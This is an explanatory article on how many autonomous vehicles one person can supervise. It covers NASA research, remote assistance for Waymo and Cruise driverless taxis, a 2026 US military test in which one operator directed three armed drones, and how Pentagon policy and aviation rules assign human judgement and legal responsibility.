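The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random and that every supervisor can handle every drone equally well. A storm can break the first assumption by triggering requests from dozens of drones at once. The second fails if a supervisor has to find out where an unfamiliar drone is and what it was doing. If that added 30 seconds to each request, sharing would double the work, although requests would still rarely wait in ordinary conditions.

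NASA's researchers proposed that the possible ratio depends on how long a vehicle can be neglected, how long it takes to serve, and how requests are spread over time. Better automation and working agreements would lengthen neglect time, while plays and prepared responses to failures would shorten service time. A display that predicted when each vehicle would need attention would help supervisors spread out the work. For example, they could deal with one drone early if three more were going to need attention in ten minutes.

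They planned to measure these quantities with Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that supplied internet access from high-altitude balloons. The measurements would include delays in the radio link, the vehicle's response and the time a person needs to start work on a new problem. They also wanted to write plays for events that affect a whole network at once, where sharing supervisors helps least. Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021. The NASA figures are research goals, so neither shows that four people can safely supervise 400 drones.

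### Cars that ask questions

Driverless taxis have gone furthest in using requests for help. Waymo described its method in a 2024 post, *Fleet response*. When a car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the surroundings through the car's cameras. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path. The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout and can reject the suggestion.

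This resembles Fong's collaborative control and avoids most of the danger of steering through a delayed video link. But a worker who misreads the picture could still give a wrong answer and send the car towards a closed road.

Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, gave more detail about its staffing in November 2023. It had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and a car was in contact with an assistant for 2 to 4 per cent of its time on the road. The company said its staff answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. At those rates, 15 cars would take up at least 30 per cent of an assistant's time, and 20 cars up to 80 per cent. The upper figure is above the 70 per cent at which several studies found that performance fell.

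Three seconds is only the time until a person responds, whereas Scholtz's average of 161 seconds for off-road vehicles covered whole interventions. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so it has to brake for a child without waiting for a person to respond.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Waymo's more recent figures suggest a much higher ratio of cars to remote assistants. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so each assistant would have had fewer than 43 on the road.

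A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the limit of such averages. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a confirmation request first. With lights out across much of the city, many cars sent requests at about the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waiting was the cars' safe default, but a car waiting in a junction blocks other traffic. NASA's proposed plays for network-wide events would suit this situation, since one decision about dead traffic lights could have resolved hundreds of requests.

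### Three drones and three targets

In January 2026, the US military used a small group of drones under one operator to blow up inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding in Florida. According to a defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), the operator commanded three types of first-person-view drone, which carried explosives, shared a communication system and struck their targets almost simultaneously. Drones of this kind normally send video to a pilot's goggles. DefenseScoop also describes a fourth drone in the official video, a "leader" that guided the other three.

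The official did not say whether or how the drones used artificial intelligence. Auterion, whose software coordinated them, calls them autonomous and says they destroyed three separate targets. According to The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm*, the operator assigned the objectives, and the software handled navigation, formation, separation between the drones and the final approach. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, adds that the drones organise their attacks by set priorities, communicate directly with one another, and each continue their task if they lose contact with the operator.

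DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* cites the company's date of 13 January. The accounts agree that one person directed three armed drones, but none reports how often the drones missed in practice runs, how busy the operator was or how the system would have responded to a mistaken order. The targets were inflatable tanks on a range, so the test didn't require anyone to distinguish enemy vehicles from civilian ones.

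The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to try out ways of fighting with AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that the department was still inviting companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge two months later. The Orchestrator challenge was also unfinished in November. Auterion, the supplier, expected its system to see combat in Ukraine within months of the test and thought the US Army might field it by the end of the year.

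Ukraine comes closest to routine military use, though on a small scale. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current "swarms" as one operator with several platforms, and finds that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on the battlefield there. One Ukrainian system has flown up to 25 drones in tests but usually flies three, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The operator marks out a zone, orders strikes on targets seen in the scout's video and can call off the mission. The drones decide when each bomber acts, based on its distance, battery and remaining bombs.

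That system also has a planner and a navigator, so three people typically work with three drones. It may still be useful because the bombers coordinate their attacks and don't each need a pilot throughout the flight. But it has not achieved the saving that Miller and DARPA had hoped for, a crew with fewer people than aircraft.

### What must a person decide about weapons?

US policy on autonomous weapons does not set a ratio either. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to steer the weapon or approve every shot. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

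The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. If the operator at Camp Blanding picked out each inflatable tank, the drones were semi-autonomous, however much of the flying they did themselves. If the operator had sent them to a field and told them to destroy any tanks they found, the drones would have been autonomous. Senior officials must generally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, although the directive exempts some defensive and non-lethal systems.

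An attack also has to stay within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get further instructions, and without a radio link it can only break off. The operator therefore has to consider before launch what might change. If the drones need four minutes to reach a column of vehicles and contact fails after one, nobody can call them back when an ambulance joins the column in the third minute.

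### Who decides and who is responsible?

The three sectors leave different decisions to the person, although in all of them the vehicles do the steering.

| | Delivery drones | Driverless taxis | Three-drone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether to pause the service or order a landing | How to answer a car's question | Which objectives to attack |
| What the vehicles or their software decide | Which drone takes an order, its route and most avoidance | All driving, including whether to follow advice | Navigation, formation, separation and final approach |
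| Who is responsible | The remote pilot under Part 107; mainly the company under the proposed Part 108 | Chiefly the company that runs the service, under state law | The commander and the operator |
| Closest form of delegation | Rule policy | Request for help | Play |

Few of these organisations use the researchers' terms. A delivery company refers to operating limits, but a ceiling of 400 feet and a boundary round the service area are rule policies that the aircraft's software must follow on every flight. The pilot gives very few orders. A driverless taxi also follows many fixed rules, and it sends questions to a human supervisor when the rules don't settle a case.

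The strike at Camp Blanding comes closest to a play because one order started a coordinated action by several vehicles. The set priorities that Chip.pl mentions sound like a value policy within the play, and would matter most if there were more targets than drones. It is unclear whether the operator could have changed one drone's part in the attack without cancelling the rest, as Miller's playbook is meant to allow.

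In these sectors, legal responsibility cannot pass to the machine. Miller's contract frees a subordinate from blame for following instructions, but a drone can't be fined, sued or court-martialled. Part 107 holds the pilot responsible for the flight even when the software chose the route. Part 108 would shift most of that responsibility to the company, which chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how many aircraft to assign to each of them. A flight coordinator with 40 drones would then be less likely to be blamed for someone else's staffing decision.

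Responsibility is harder to assign when supervisors share a fleet. For example, one supervisor might send a drone around a storm, and a colleague might take over five minutes later without knowing that its battery is low. If the drone then falls on a parked car, both supervisors' decisions may have contributed. The proposed duty to record who was assigned to each flight would help investigators only if the company also recorded when the second supervisor took over and what that supervisor could see.
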